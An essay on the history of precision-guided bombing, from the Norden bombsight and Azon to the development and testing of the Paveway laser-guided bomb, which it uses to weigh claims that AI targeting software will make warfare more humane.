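# The laser-guided bomb and the history of precision munitions as a precedent for AI-enabled warfare

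## What precision means and what has been claimed for it

A precision-guided munition is a bomb or missile that corrects its own path toward a chosen aim point after release. A laser-guided bomb steers toward laser light reflected from the target, which comes from a separate laser, called a designator, in an aircraft or on the ground. The US Air Force first used one in combat in Vietnam in 1968, and the American series is called Paveway. Before then, an air force that wanted to destroy a bridge had to drop a great many bombs, most of which missed. The hope that guidance would spare civilians is now part of the Pentagon's definition of such a munition, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports as a "guided weapon intended to destroy a point target and minimize collateral damage". Collateral damage is the harm an attack does to civilians and their property.

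Supporters of military AI now promise much the same for software that finds and ranks targets, but reports from Gaza have put the promise in doubt, as Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes. There is no long record of AI-assisted bombing to check yet, but the record for guided bombs covers more than half a century of campaigns, with counts of bombs, strikes and deaths that vary in quality. How far that record bears on AI depends on whether AI improves the same part of an air strike that guidance improved, and on what people mean when they call a way of bombing humane.

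### The steps of a strike

An air strike takes six steps: finding a possible target, identifying what or who it is, deciding whether to attack, aiming a weapon, hitting the target, and assessing the result. The U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018) divides the sequence slightly differently, into find, fix, track, target and engage. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* adds "assess" as a sixth step. "Fix" means working out the target's coordinates, and "target" means choosing the weapon and the aircraft or launcher that will carry it.

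Guidance improves a bomb's aim and its chance of hitting. The seeker and fins steer the bomb in the seconds between release and impact, and by then someone has already found a building, judged it to be a headquarters and approved the attack. Jeffrey Stern, who wrote a history of the Paveway bomb, told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that a weapon is "only as precise as the intelligence you have" (Bateman and Stern (2026), in *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars*).

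AI decision-support systems are software that gathers surveillance data and proposes, ranks or tracks targets for human approval. They are used mostly before an attack is carried out. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. It finds that militaries are reportedly already using AI in the second phase to nominate and prioritise targets, for instance by flagging a person whose habits resemble those of other suspects.

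*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced by the civilian harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional strike using technology that it says is already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Software that scans satellite images flags a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, and a program's translation of it includes the words "launching soon". Registration data link the phone to a man of thirty, and a scoring system rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. A drone's software then classes four people loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike. None of these steps depends on the accuracy of the bomb, so a laser-guided bomb would hit the community centre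 even if the translation was wrong.

Defenders of such systems place them at the same point. An article on Israeli practice in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* says that the Israeli military uses AI only to gather intelligence, early in a target's "life cycle", and that people, including legal advisers, check the results later. The dispute is over how much these later checks are worth. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the software shapes the options before any human sees them.

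The division is not perfectly clean. Blanchard and Bruun also describe software that tracks a chosen target, helps to select a munition or assesses damage afterwards, and some commentators hope AI will improve collateral damage estimates, which forecast how many civilians a strike may kill. Guidance also affects the decision to strike, because a commander who trusts the bomb to hit may approve attacks that he would otherwise have refused. This effect is central to much of the later history.

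### Aiming error and target error

Two kinds of mistake follow from these steps. In an aiming error, the bomb misses the point the crew aimed at. In a target error, the bomb hits that point, but somebody chose the wrong place or person. Official documents can blur this distinction. The Congressional Research Service writes that a guided munition can correct for "targeting errors", by which it must mean aiming errors, since no seeker can tell that the building under the laser spot is a clinic.

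Better guidance can even make a target error worse. If intelligence officers pick the wrong building, an inaccurate bomb will often miss it, while an accurate bomb will destroy it. The defence analyst Carl Conetta (2017) lists American "precision strikes" that mistakenly hit mosques, hospital complexes, wedding parties and a neutral country's embassy, and he counts many hundreds of civilians killed in strikes on wrong targets.

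Aiming error has a standard measure, the circular error probable (CEP): the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. To get from a CEP to the chance of a hit, suppose that a bomb's miss distances, sideways and along the line of flight, each follow a bell curve with the same spread σ, centred on the aim point. The chance of landing within a distance r is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²), which statisticians call the Rayleigh distribution. A US Army report, *Circular Probable Error for Circular and Noncircular Gaussian Impacts*, works from this case before it takes up less regular ones. Setting the chance to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ, and putting that back into the formula removes σ:

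p = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

The formula gives 50% when r equals the CEP and 94% when r is twice the CEP. If n bombs fall independently, the chance that at least one lands within r is 1 − 2^(−n(r/CEP)²). A 90% chance requires about 3.32 × (CEP/r)² bombs.

Richard Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* gives a CEP of 400 feet for unguided bombing from medium altitude in Vietnam. At that accuracy, a bomb has about a 0.17% chance of landing within 20 feet of its target. If only a bomb that close will destroy the target, an air force needs about 1,330 bombs for a 90% chance of destroying it. With a CEP of 25 feet, each bomb has about a 36% chance, and six are enough. Twenty-five feet is a cautious figure for early laser-guided bombs, since almost half of them hit the target outright and most of the others landed within that distance, according to the National Museum of the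 U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer*.

The gain is so large because the number of bombs needed is proportional to the square of the CEP, so cutting the CEP by a factor of 16 cuts the number of bombs by a factor of about 256. Hallion's table for a 60-by-100-foot target shows the same effect, with 1,100 bombs needed at a CEP of 1,000 feet and 176 at 400 feet. People thought of guidance as humane because, of the 1,330 unguided bombs, about 665 land more than 400 feet from the aim point and hit whatever is there.

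Both totals assume that errors are independent and centred on the target, but real errors often are neither. *Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* quotes a definition that centres the circle on "the target or mean point of impact", which can be different places. A misjudged wind shifts a whole pattern of bombs to one side, so that they land close together and all miss. Bombs dropped by one aircraft on one pass also share its errors, so their chances of hitting are not independent and 1,330 would be too few. Six guided bombs would be too few as well if smoke hid the laser spot from all of them. The figures are only a guide to the scale of the difference.

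Target error has no counterpart to the CEP. An air force can drop bombs on a test range and measure where they land, but it can't measure in the same way how often its analysts or software mistake a civilian for a fighter, because in war the truth about the person often comes out after the strike or never. Blanchard and Bruun write that AI's faults can likewise be so hard to see that people notice them only after significant harm.

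Civilians also die when nobody has made an error. According to an article in The Conversation, a 2,000-pound bomb can kill people several hundred metres away, while its guidance kit brings it within 10 to 30 metres of the target. A family living 150 metres from a correctly chosen, correctly struck building can therefore still be killed, even though that distance is greater than the old 400-foot CEP. Utrecht University researchers therefore distinguish accuracy, the capacity to strike the point aimed at, from precision, which for them includes the blast radius and the whole process of targeting.

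### Strikes and deaths per strike

One identity helps in reading every campaign:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

A strike here means one attack on one target, however many bombs it takes. By definition, total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike. The equation separates two quantities that can move in opposite directions, since guidance can lower deaths per strike while the number of strikes rises. If deaths per strike fall to a fifth, total deaths fall only if there are fewer than five times as many strikes.

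*Precision Paradox and Myths of Precision Strike in Modern Armed Conflict*, by the military theory writer Amos Fox, disputes the idea that precision strike is a "more civilised and antiseptic" way to wage war. Fox thinks that accurate strikes often fail to achieve what the commander wanted, so he orders more. *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?*, in The National Interest, illustrates the argument with a small example, in which five guided strikes that kill one civilian each are worse than a single unguided strike that kills two and achieves its aim. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the unguided bomb succeeds on the first attempt, which the CEP arithmetic makes unlikely against a small target. Hallion argues the reverse, that a higher chance of a hit makes repeat strikes less likely. He is surely right about bridges, but Fox's case is stronger when the target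 is an armed movement that replaces its dead.

A simpler reason strikes can multiply is that each one needs fewer aircraft. In Hallion's table the 176 unguided bombs needed 44 aircraft, whereas in the Gulf War one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could expect to hit its target. The same fleet can therefore attack many more places in a night. Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency increases use enough to cancel part or all of the saving. Bateman suggests something similar for Gaza, where use on a large enough scale could cancel the benefit of precise weapons. The identity cannot prove a rebound, though, because strikes may increase for reasons unrelated to guidance, such as a longer war or an enemy that holds more ground.

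### The legal rules

Three rules of the law of war relevant to precision appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text.

Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military targets. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian (Article 50). Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker may expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions in attack (Article 57) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful,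 and to give warning where circumstances permit.

Guided bombs mainly help attackers meet the duty to choose careful means. The duty to verify targets concerns target error, which AI might reduce or make worse. Proportionality is judged separately for each attack, based on what the attacker expects beforehand, and it doesn't limit the number of attacks. Guided bombs can therefore make more strikes lawful, even when attackers apply the rule honestly. For example, a raid on a headquarters in a crowded district may be unlawful with unguided bombs, because the expected deaths are excessive, but lawful with a guided one.

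According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. But the rules on conducting attacks are also customary law, according to the ICRC's legal casebook, and customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### Four meanings of "more humane"

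When officials call precise bombing humane, they seldom specify the comparison. On 21 March 2003, as the air war over Iraq began, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld rejected any likeness to the bombing of the Second World War and praised "the care that goes into it, the humanity that goes into it" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2003). He was referring to both the weapons and the choice of targets. Phillip Meilinger (2015), in *Sanctuary from Above*, calls airpower "probably the most discriminate weapon that exists". Such statements can carry any of four claims: that guided bombing takes fewer bombs per target, kills fewer civilians per strike, kills fewer civilians over a whole war, or does not make governments more willing to go to war.

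The claim that precision reduces the number of bombs needed per target is the easiest to establish, because it can be checked against both bombing records and the CEP formula. By itself, it is a claim about efficiency and says nothing about harm to civilians.

Whether a strike kills fewer civilians depends on the size of the bomb, who is nearby and what the attacker wants, as well as on accuracy. *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, an article on the European Consortium for Political Research's political science blog, The Loop, argues that some governments use accurate weapons to hit civilians on purpose.

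The claim about a whole war depends on the number of strikes and on what the same government would have done without guided bombs. It might have fought a bloodier campaign, a smaller one, or none. Anyone who compares Baghdad with Dresden implicitly assumes the bloodier campaign.

The last claim is the hardest to test. Hallion reports that precision gives leaders a freedom to use force near civilians that they never had before, and he lists the confidence it gives them among its greatest advantages. Stern describes much the same freedom as a temptation. His example is the American bombing of Libya under President Reagan, which a small circle planned without notifying Congress. He thinks the attack was possible only because of guided bombs and longer-range aircraft. Casualty figures cannot test this judgement about what a president would otherwise have done. That would take evidence about whom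 the leaders consulted, what other means they had, and whether they had turned down similar attacks when the bombs were less accurate.

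## Precision bombing before the laser, 1917 to 1953

The idea that accurate bombing would make war less deadly is half a century older than the laser-guided bomb. American officers developed it during the First World War in reaction to the slaughter in the trenches. Edgar Gorrell, who drew up the first American plan for a bomber offensive against an enemy country, wrote in January 1918 that "accurate bombing on a large scale is a new science". Billy Mitchell, later the best-known American campaigner for air power, flew over the Western Front in 1917 and crossed in minutes the lines that armies had failed to break in three years. According to Clodfelter's *Beneficial Bombing* (2010), both men came to believe that a modern country could fight only while its arms plants, fuel works and railways kept running. They expected bombers to destroy these with few deaths and end the war without a clash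 of armies.

*Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie, 2002) quotes Mitchell's published prediction from 1925 that the "saving of lives, manpower, and expenditures will be tremendous for the winning side". Other airmen expected fewer deaths on both sides. But the theory always involved civilians. Mitchell's list of targets included food centres, and the airmen expected the loss of power and transport to break the population's will, because people relied on these services in daily life.

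In the 1930s the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained the army's air officers, turned these ideas into a doctrine. Large bombers would fly in formation by day and hit the few industries on which the enemy's war effort depended. In August 1941 former instructors at the school wrote the American plan for an air war against Germany. They thought bombing might make an invasion of Europe unnecessary.

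### The Norden bombsight in trials and over Germany

A bomber crew can make a bomb more accurate by releasing it at a better point or by steering it on the way down. The US Army tried steering first. From 1917 American engineers built small pilotless aircraft packed with explosive, in which a gyroscope held the course and a counter cut the engine after a set distance. All thirteen that the army tested in 1919 crashed. By 1922 the engineer Lawrence Sperry could use radio to direct an aircraft over a target thirty miles away, but the equipment remained unreliable, and the army cancelled the work in 1932, according to Gillespie. By then it expected the bombsight to provide the accuracy it wanted.

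The Norden bombsight was a stabilised telescope joined to a mechanical computer. The bombardier kept the target in view while the device used the aircraft's height, speed and drift to calculate when to release the bombs. Airmen spoke of dropping a bomb into a pickle barrel. *The Long Road to Desert Storm and Beyond* (Blackwelder, 1992) reports that in 1935 a bomb group using the sight in California missed by an average of 164 feet from 15,000 feet. The crews flew on clear days and were not under fire.

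The US Army Air Forces began bombing from England on 17 August 1942. Ten days later their bomber commander, Ira Eaker, reported that 25% of bombs fell within 250 yards of the aim point and 40% within 500 yards. He thought this accuracy made day bombing ten times as effective as night bombing against small targets. After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government team of about a thousand people, inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas. According to its summary reports, collected in Air University Press's *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point, a much lower share than Eaker's figures implied. The monthly share peaked at 70% in February 1945.

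If misses follow a bell curve, the trials' average miss of 164 feet means a CEP of about 154 feet, and the 20% hit rate within 1,000 feet over Germany means a CEP of about 1,760 feet. The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the CEP, so the air force needed very roughly 130 times as many over Germany as the trials implied.

The Survey blamed the gap on weather, German defences and hurried training. Cloud, fog, industrial haze and smoke screens hid the target. German fighters forced the bombers to fly in tight formations for defence, so their bombs fell in a broad pattern, only part of which could cover a small factory. The rest landed on neighbouring plants, built-up areas or open fields.

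Anti-aircraft guns further reduced accuracy by keeping the bombers high and their bombing runs short. A bomb dropped from high up fell through more changes in wind and air density, and the bombsight could not correct its path after release. A short run made errors at release more likely, and small errors at release became large ones on the ground. By Gillespie's account, a three-degree change of heading moved the impact by 600 feet, and bombardiers had orders to hold the aircraft straight and level for the last ten to fifteen seconds, which was hard to do under fire. In a 1943 raid on Bremen, the Americans sent 100 bombers, although their planners had calculated that the job needed 300. They lost sixteen B-17s, each with a crew of ten, and destroyed perhaps half of the target factory.

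### From factories to cities

The Royal Air Force had already given up daylight raids on German industry because it lost too many aircraft. It then tried the same targets at night but could not find them, and from 1942 it bombed cities. The Americans held to daylight attacks on industry, but when cloud covered the target they bombed through it by radar. If the target was a rail yard or factory in the middle of a town, this came close to bombing the town. The Survey estimated that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians, but did not divide the total between the two air forces.

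The doctrine did influence commanders to some extent. In May 1944 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, tried a winged bomb that glided toward Cologne under an automatic pilot. Bombs of this type missed by 3,000 to 5,000 feet in range. According to the Air Force historian Mets in *Seeking Guidance*, the Eighth's commanders rejected the weapon because it looked to them like area bombing. The doctrine had less influence later that year. In a project called Aphrodite, crews packed worn-out bombers with 20,000 pounds of explosive and tried to fly them by radio into German rocket sites in France. After the trials failed, Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, proposed letting the remaining aircraft come down anywhere in Germany to frighten people. Carl Spaatz, the American bomber commander in Europe, objected, but he suggested targeting undefended towns that had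 some industry instead. On 14 February 1945, American B-17s dropped incendiaries and high explosive on Dresden, in the same month as the Survey's best accuracy figure.

B-29 bombers began flying against Japan from the Mariana Islands in November 1944, attacking mainly aircraft-engine plants from about 30,000 feet. Fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target areas. Even so, the raids frightened the Japanese into hastily dispersing the plants, which cut engine production sharply. On 9 March 1945 the Americans switched to bombing cities at night with incendiaries, from an average of 7,000 feet. The first raid dropped 1,667 tons on Tokyo and burned fifteen square miles of its most crowded districts. Most estimates of the death toll are between 80,000 and 100,000. Within ten days the bombers had burned 31 square miles of four cities and lost 22 aircraft.

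Accuracy then improved because weak Japanese defences let the B-29s fly lower by day too, and 35% to 40% of their bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. But the fire raids continued. By the end of the war the Americans had aimed 104,000 tons of bombs at 66 urban areas, about 70% of the tonnage that the Survey lists by type of target, and 14,150 tons at aircraft factories.

The doctrine of precision bombing did not prevent area bombing once accuracy fell short and the pressure to win grew, nor did it lead commanders back to precision when accuracy recovered. Poor accuracy explains why they looked for another method in March 1945, but their goals explain why they kept to it in June. Clodfelter describes those goals as a quick end to the war with fewer American dead. The Allies were also demanding unconditional surrender, an aim that set no limit on destruction.

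The airmen still thought they were pursuing humane war. They went on arguing, as Holland also finds in *Fighting with Conscience*, that bombing shortened the war and saved lives on both sides. They now promised humane results from the war as a whole rather than from each raid, and nobody could check that. The Survey's findings leave room for doubt about the argument, since it estimated that the blockade alone would have cut Japanese war production by 40% to 50% from its 1944 peak by August 1945. It still concluded, with hindsight, that burning the cities while wrecking the railways had been right.

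### The first guided bombs

Germany was the first to sink a major warship with a guided bomb, the Fritz X. The armour-piercing bomb weighed more than 3,000 pounds and had a radio receiver, movable control surfaces and a bright flare in its tail. A bomber released it from about 18,000 feet, some three miles from the ship. The pilot then throttled back and lowered the flaps so that the bomb drew ahead and came into view. The bombardier watched the flare and used a joystick to keep it lined up with the ship until impact.

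On 9 September 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian fleet with the Fritz X guided bomb as it sailed to surrender to the Allies, sinking the battleship *Roma* and killing 1,254 men. In training a good bombardier could bring the bomb within 15 feet of a moving target. In combat about 30% hit, and Blackwelder counts one ship sunk and four damaged in 28 attacks up to February 1944. The bomber flew slowly and straight after releasing the bomb, which made it an easy target, and the method was no longer viable once the Allies controlled the air. Hitler had also forbidden the bomb's use over land, for fear that the Allies would recover a dud and copy it.

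The American Azon was simpler. Engineers replaced the tail of an ordinary 1,000-pound bomb with a unit that held a gyroscope, a radio receiver, a rudder and a flare. The gyroscope stopped the bomb from rolling, and the bombardier steered it left or right with a switch. He could not correct its range, so it was called Azon, for "azimuth only". Because the bomb fell almost directly beneath the aircraft, he could see it drift to one side but could hardly tell whether it would land short or long. Azon therefore suited long, narrow targets such as bridges and railway lines.

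Azon did badly in Europe. Drawing on the army's wartime letters and reports, Gordon finds in *A Case History of Azon, An Azimuth Guided Bomb* that twelve missions from England up to September 1944 destroyed one bridge for certain. Haze hid the bomb's flare, and the bombers flew at 20,000 feet or more, although tests had shown that about 10,000 feet was best. The pilot could not dodge anti-aircraft fire without spoiling the bombardier's view. One unit of medium bombers tried Azon once and never used it again.

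The Azon guided bomb worked against bridges in Burma. The first mission, on 27 December 1944, targeted a railway bridge that Allied bombers had attacked for two years without damaging it. Three aircraft each made three passes at 9,300 feet, dropping one Azon and one ordinary bomb per pass. The Azons brought down the centre span and damaged another, while all the ordinary bombs missed. Over seven missions, crews dropped 154 Azons at 17 bridges, 14 of which were confirmed destroyed. The adviser who had brought the method to Burma estimated that one in five Azons did damage, compared with at most one in fifty ordinary bombs, but the second figure was a guess and he had a stake in the result.

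The later record in Burma is less striking but still good. The usual figure is 27 bridges for 459 Azons, or 17 bombs a bridge. Blackwelder also gives a theatre-wide total of 41 bridges for 1,357 bombs, or 33 a bridge. Conditions were easier than in Europe, with clearer skies and few Japanese guns, so crews could fly low and make another pass.

By then the army had stopped making the bomb. It had ordered 110,600 Azon tails but cancelled the order in the autumn of 1944 after 14,070. The advancing armies needed the bridges of France intact, the weather in Europe was poor, and the Allies had so many bombers and bombs that mass raids were easier.

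### Korea and the turn to nuclear weapons

Razon, the next model, added control in range. Engineers modified the Norden sight to help the bombardier judge where along the track the bomb would land. B-29s dropped 489 Razons in Korea from August 1950. Only 331 responded to the controls, partly because the tail units had corroded in storage and technicians lacked the equipment to tune the receivers, though reliability reached 96% in the last 150. The bombs destroyed 15 bridges, but at 1,000 pounds they were too small for such targets, and each bridge took four direct hits on average.

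Tarzon put Razon's guidance on a 12,000-pound British bomb. Mets counts six bridges destroyed with 30 bombs. Blackwelder gives 27 successes in 33 drops, which is hard to reconcile with his own report that only one of the ten dropped in December 1950 hit anything. On 29 March 1951, three B-29s set out with Tarzons for the bridges at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border. One turned back with engine trouble and another missed. The third, with the group commander aboard, came down at sea, and its bomb exploded and killed the crew. Investigators later found that the tail could tear off when a jettisoned bomb hit water, which armed the fuse. The Air Force suspended Tarzon that spring and sent all its guided-bomb equipment home in October.

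The Air Force had little reason to keep pursuing precision bombing, because nuclear weapons seemed to have made accuracy unimportant. The crew that bombed Hiroshima aimed with a Norden sight and missed by 800 feet, which made no difference. Gillespie argues that the Air Force, independent of the army from 1947, took the atomic bomb as proof that the theorists of the 1920s had been right, and so saw no need to study why precision had failed over Germany. After the Korean truce in 1953, the Eisenhower administration planned to answer any similar invasion with the threat of nuclear attack, a policy that left no role for better ways of destroying bridges.

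The Air Force let work on radio-guided bombs stop, and both money and organisation contributed. The army's Ordnance Department still developed the Air Force's ordinary bombs, so few people in the Air Force had a career in improving them, while missiles, jets and nuclear weapons had many advocates. The remaining technical obstacles were modest. Mets judged that brighter flares, a stronger joint between bomb and tail, and more reliable radios required engineering time but no new science. With these improvements, a bomber crew would still have had to fly a steady course while the bomb fell, but it would have needed far fewer sorties against each bridge.

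## How the laser-guided bomb was designed and tested, 1962 to 1968

The guided bomb's return began with the Army, which wanted a better way to stop tanks. Theodore Maiman had built the first working laser, a device that emits a narrow, intense beam of light, in 1960, and for a while people called it a solution looking for a problem. In 1963 the Army's Missile Command, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, studied the laser's military uses. By Gillespie's account, most of that study concerned lasers that would injure enemy soldiers directly, and guidance was a secondary use. A soldier would hold the beam on a tank, and a missile would steer toward the reflected light.

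*The Laser-Guided Bomb* (deLeon, 1974) reconstructs what happened next, mostly from interviews with participants. It was written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The first obstacle was weight. A steady laser needed so much power that the equipment weighed more than 40 pounds, too much for a foot soldier to carry into a fight. In late 1962 David Salonimer, a civilian engineer at Missile Command, calculated that the beam didn't have to be steady. A seeker, the part of a missile that finds the target, could follow short, very bright flashes at regular intervals, and a flashing laser could use a much smaller power source.

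By the end of 1964, two companies under contract to Missile Command had seekers working in the laboratory. The Army then cut the funding because the enemy in Vietnam was not using tanks and it saw too few ground targets that would justify the weapon. Salonimer used to joke that if he told the generals he had invented an antigravity machine, they would ask him to explain what it was for.

### A bridge, a fund and a weekend

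Salonimer and a colleague, Norman Bell, got permission to offer their results to the other services. At a meeting in Orlando in April 1965, their work interested Colonel Joseph Davis, who commanded a small unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The unit's job was to find technology that could help quickly in Vietnam. Davis had flown fighters in Korea, where commanders often sent a dozen or more aircraft against a single bridge. He asked whether the seeker could steer a falling bomb, and Salonimer and Bell said it could.

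Davis had no budget for this, but the Air Force had just set up a fund, Project 1559, for small projects that might yield a weapon within about a year. It held $815,000 in its first year, and officials could draw on it without waiting for the normal budget. deLeon thinks the bomb might never have been started without the fund. The fund backed 304 projects, and about a third reached full production.

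Davis invited four companies to bid. One declined and he thought another's bid inadequate, which left Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, and Texas Instruments, a Dallas electronics firm that made guidance parts for the Navy's Shrike missile. Weldon Word, an engineer at Texas Instruments, was looking for missile contracts. He told Gillespie that Davis showed him some photographs, including one of the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. They counted more than 800 craters around the bridge, which was still standing. Davis later called on a Friday and asked for a proposal by 7 a.m. on Monday. Word and one colleague wrote eighteen pages by hand over the weekend, with pencil sketches of a bomb that had its seeker fixed to one wing. The design would not have worked, but the proposal got the project going.

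### How the bomb finds the light

Both companies designed a kit that ground crews could attach to an ordinary bomb, at first the Air Force's standard 750-pound M-117. The designator puts a spot of infrared light on the target, which is invisible to the eye but scatters upward. A lens at the front of the bomb focuses some of this light onto a detector divided into four quarters. When the bomb is heading for the spot, all four quarters receive the same amount of light. If one receives more, the electronics move the fins until the light is even again.

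The bomb has no engine and can only adjust its path as it falls, so the crew must release it where it can still reach the target and its detector can pick up the reflected laser light. Airmen call this region the basket. A bomb dropped outside it falls like an unguided bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010), the cone of reflected light was almost a mile across at the usual bombing height, and several aircraft could drop bombs into it while one kept the laser on the target. After release, the bomb had about half a minute to correct errors in its path.

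The two designs steered the bomb differently. Autonetics adapted a seeker from the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, held it steady with a gyroscope and used proportional steering, in which the fins turn a little for a small error and a lot for a large one. The bomb would follow a smooth curve. The Texas Instruments fins were either centred or turned as far as they would go, a method called "bang-bang", so the bomb zigzagged down to the target.

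Most specialists in the Air Force and at Missile Command expected proportional steering to work better than on-off steering. Earlier Army and Navy tests had suggested that a weapon could not steer efficiently if its seeker measured the direction of an error but not its size. Azon's simple switch had worked in Burma, but only against long, narrow targets.

Texas Instruments also did without the gyroscope. One of Word's engineers, Dick Johnson, put the detector in a swivelling housing with a ring-shaped tail, like a badminton shuttlecock, so that the airflow kept it pointing along the bomb's path. Johnson checked the size of the wings and fins by dropping ten-inch models into a swimming pool. When he and Word presented the seeker in August 1965, the officials laughed until Salonimer went to the blackboard and persuaded them that the theory was sound.

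The officials decided not to choose on paper. In November 1965 the Air Force contracted with Autonetics for five guided test bombs at $442,000 and with Texas Instruments for nine at $264,000. That is about $88,000 a bomb against $29,000. (Word remembered a contract for a dozen bombs at $99,000. This is close to his company's first bid, which deLeon says later rose to pay for instruments and extra tests.)

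### The trials at Eglin

The drops took place at Eglin in the second half of 1966. A laser on a tripod, about 1,000 feet from the target, marked the aim point for all but the last drop. deLeon gives each bomb's miss distance.

| Drop | Autonetics | Texas Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 975 feet (the bomb rolled out of control) | 148 feet |
| 2 | 82 feet (the guidance unit came loose in flight) | 78 feet |
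| 3 | 24 feet | electronic failure |
| 4 | 52 feet | electronic failure |
| 5 | not dropped | 27 feet |
| 6 | | 27 feet |
| 7 | | 12 feet |
| 8 | | 10 feet |

After four drops each, Autonetics had a slightly better record than Texas Instruments, though deLeon sees little difference between the two at that point. The second Autonetics bomb shows why a single miss distance is weak evidence of how well the guidance worked. Its guidance had come loose, so it fell as an ordinary bomb, yet it still landed within 82 feet of the target. Steering may therefore have contributed little to the accuracy of the Texas Instruments bomb that missed by 78 feet.

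Texas Instruments' cheaper design won because the company had more bombs left and could correct the faults that earlier drops revealed. After the second drop its engineers realigned the sensor and fitted larger fins. After two failures, one of which Gillespie traces to wiring that swapped up with down and left with right, they moved the seeker from a strut on the fin to the nose of the bomb. After the sixth drop they rotated the seeker relative to the fins, which made the bomb respond better, and the misses fell from 27 feet to 12 and 10. Autonetics also learned from its failures, and redesigned its roll control after the first drop, but its whole budget bought only five bombs. Neither company dropped the last bomb listed in its contract, because the test staff thought they had enough data.

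Eight bombs are a small sample, and the last four a smaller one, but those four are better evidence than their miss distances alone suggest, because the test managers deliberately made the drops harder. The target for the sixth was an Army truck. They released the seventh with an aim point 1,000 feet from the target and the eighth with one 500 feet away. An unguided bomb would have missed by roughly those distances, so on these two drops the steering must have brought the bombs toward the target. For the eighth, a man in a light aircraft held the laser on the target while an F-4 fighter dropped the bomb, and the result was the best of the series.

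Word told Gillespie about one more drop, which deLeon does not mention. In January 1967 the engineers put a kit made from their remaining parts on a 3,000-pound bomb and aimed it at a wooden footbridge at Eglin. The bomb destroyed the bridge ten minutes before Word was due to brief a general at the Pentagon.

Autonetics' four drops can't show that its bomb was less accurate than Texas Instruments', since only two guided properly. Gillespie thinks more work would probably have made the Autonetics bomb accurate, but it would still have been awkward to use. The pilot had to dive straight at the target until the seeker locked on, then complete a release sequence of at least ten seconds. The aircraft needed new wiring and could turn only gently while carrying the bomb. Crews who dropped the Fritz X and Azon had already learned that a steady, predictable approach over a defended target was dangerous.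 The Texas Instruments seeker picked up the light after release, so the crew could use any suitable aircraft without modification and fly the attack as usual.

The contest was not entirely neutral. Before anyone had dropped a bomb, Davis told his superiors that he strongly preferred the Texas Instruments design, and he then became the director of testing at Eglin. Nothing suggests that his preference affected the measurements, but he intervened when the procurement office proposed to hold Texas Instruments back for a year or more so that Autonetics could catch up. Davis called a meeting of eight senior commanders. By Word's account, they listened for about twenty minutes, asked whether the bomb would work, and recommended that the Air Force go ahead.

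### Requirement, price and a false spot

The formal requirement for a laser-guided bomb came after the bomb itself. In March 1967 the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, asked Washington for greater bombing accuracy and suggested laser guidance. The bomb's developers in Ohio had drafted the request and had it delivered to the Seventh's commander, although some of his staff had serious doubts about the idea. The Air Force did need greater accuracy. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was reluctant to approve new targets in Vietnam because the Air Force had not yet destroyed all the ones he had already allowed.

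On 21 September 1967 Air Force headquarters called for a CEP of no more than 25 feet, guidance that worked at least 80% of the time, release from a dive or from level flight, and bombs ready for combat by June 1968. deLeon admires the fact that these requirements came after the trials. Because the officials had seen the trials, they asked for something the engineers could deliver.

If four bombs in five guide properly with a CEP of 25 feet and the fifth misses altogether, the CEP formula gives each bomb about a 29% chance of landing within 20 feet of the target. Seven bombs then give a 90% chance that at least one will land that close, whereas unguided bombing from medium altitude needed about 1,330. Perfectly reliable guidance would still need six bombs, so the Air Force could tolerate a good many failures as long as the kits were cheap.

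The kits became cheap. In May 1967 the Air Force paid $1.35 million for 50, or $27,000 each. The first money had come from the budget for chemical and biological weapons. In January 1968 headquarters approved 293 more at about $16,000 each, and by 1972 *Aviation Week* reported a price of $3,100. Mass production accounts for much of the fall. Texas Instruments also replaced parts taken from the Shrike missile, such as stainless steel components, with cheaper aluminium ones. The Navy's Walleye, a television-guided bomb that the Air Force had begun to drop over North Vietnam in August 1967, cost about $35,000. Each Walleye destroyed its own camera, while the laser, the expensive part of the Paveway system, returned with the aircraft.

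This economy had a disadvantage for the crew with the laser, who had to keep it on the target until the bomb hit. A Walleye guided itself after release, so its pilot could turn away at once. Officers in Washington worried that the designating aircraft would stay too long over anti-aircraft guns, and from July 1967 the Air Force also developed its own television-guided and infrared-guided bombs.

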